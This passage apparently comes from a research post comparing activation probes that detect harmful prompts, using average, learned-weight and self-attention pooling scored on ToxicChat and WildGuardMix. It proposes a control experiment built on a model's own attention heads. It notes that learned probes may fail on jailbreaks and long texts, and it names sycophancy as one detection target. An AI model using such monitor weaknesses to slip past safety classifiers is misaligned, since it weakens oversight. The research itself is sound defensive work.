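| Pooling | Trained weights | ToxicChat | ToxicChat, trained on WildGuardMix | WildGuardMix |
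|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed (average or maximum) | 3,000 | 73.53 | 53.33 | 82.84 |
| Learned score for each token and layer | 100,000 | 80.49 | 64.81 | 85.98 |
| Self-attention | 35 million | 84.51 | 72.88 | 88.55 |

The self-attention probe is the only one in these comparisons that computes query-key scores between tokens. It performed best of the three, including on two other models. Meyoyan and Del Corro credit the improvement mainly to where the probe reads, but the self-attention probe also has 350 times as many weights as the probe above it in the table. A comparison with an equally large probe that processes tokens one by one would have been fairer.

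The middle row doesn't show that singling out a token helps, either. A function keeps its scores between $-1$ and $1$, so no token can get more than $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times the weight of another. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the most heavily weighted token gets at most 0.7% of the total weight. The gain must come from milder reweighting or the choice of layers.

For image models, *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) finds that many attention-based probes have more parameters than they need, and its smaller version performs better. *ReLope* (2026) uses a design that would suit language models too. It keeps the classifier the same and adds one query vector, which starts near zero so that training begins close to plain averaging. Any gain must come from the new weights on tokens or from the few thousand parameters that set them.

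### How to test for a match with the model

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of matching how the model reads its own representations. One result counts against the softmax, the part of an attention head that these probes copy. On small models trained on children's stories, *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (2025) tried one learned weighting vector with and without a softmax. The softmax often concentrated the weight on a single token, and plain weights did best by far. But the plain version multiplies two projections of the same token, so the ability to compute products may also have helped it.

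Last-token probes give some indirect evidence. The model's attention heads have already copied information from earlier tokens into the last one, so a probe on that token relies on what those heads gathered. Last-token probes were the best choice for compliance and sycophancy but the worst for high stakes. The successes are ambiguous, because the decisive words in the sycophancy replies were near the end anyway.

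A direct test would replace the learned weights with those of one of the model's heads:

$$f_{\text{own}} = \sum_{j=1}^{n} A_{nj}\, v^\top h_j$$

Here $A_{nj}$ is the head's attention weight from the last token to token $j$, and $h_j$ comes from the layer the head reads. Researchers would train only $v$ and compare the result with plain averaging and with a learned query on the same layer.

Researchers would also need a control for position, because a head that simply favours recent tokens would do well whenever the evidence is at the end. They could average each head's weights over many texts of the same length, which preserves its positional pattern but removes its response to content. If they pick the best of many heads, they would need to allow the same number of attempts for the control. A stricter version would replace $h_j$ with $W_V h_j$, so that the classifier receives only what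 the head passes on.

If a probe worked better with an attention head's real weights than with its averaged ones, the tokens the head attends to would be useful for detection. If a probe with a learned query did better still, there would be no reason to use the head's weights instead on data similar to the learned probe's training data. The comparison would therefore have to include long texts and jailbreaks, where a learned query can fail because its training data contained nothing like them.
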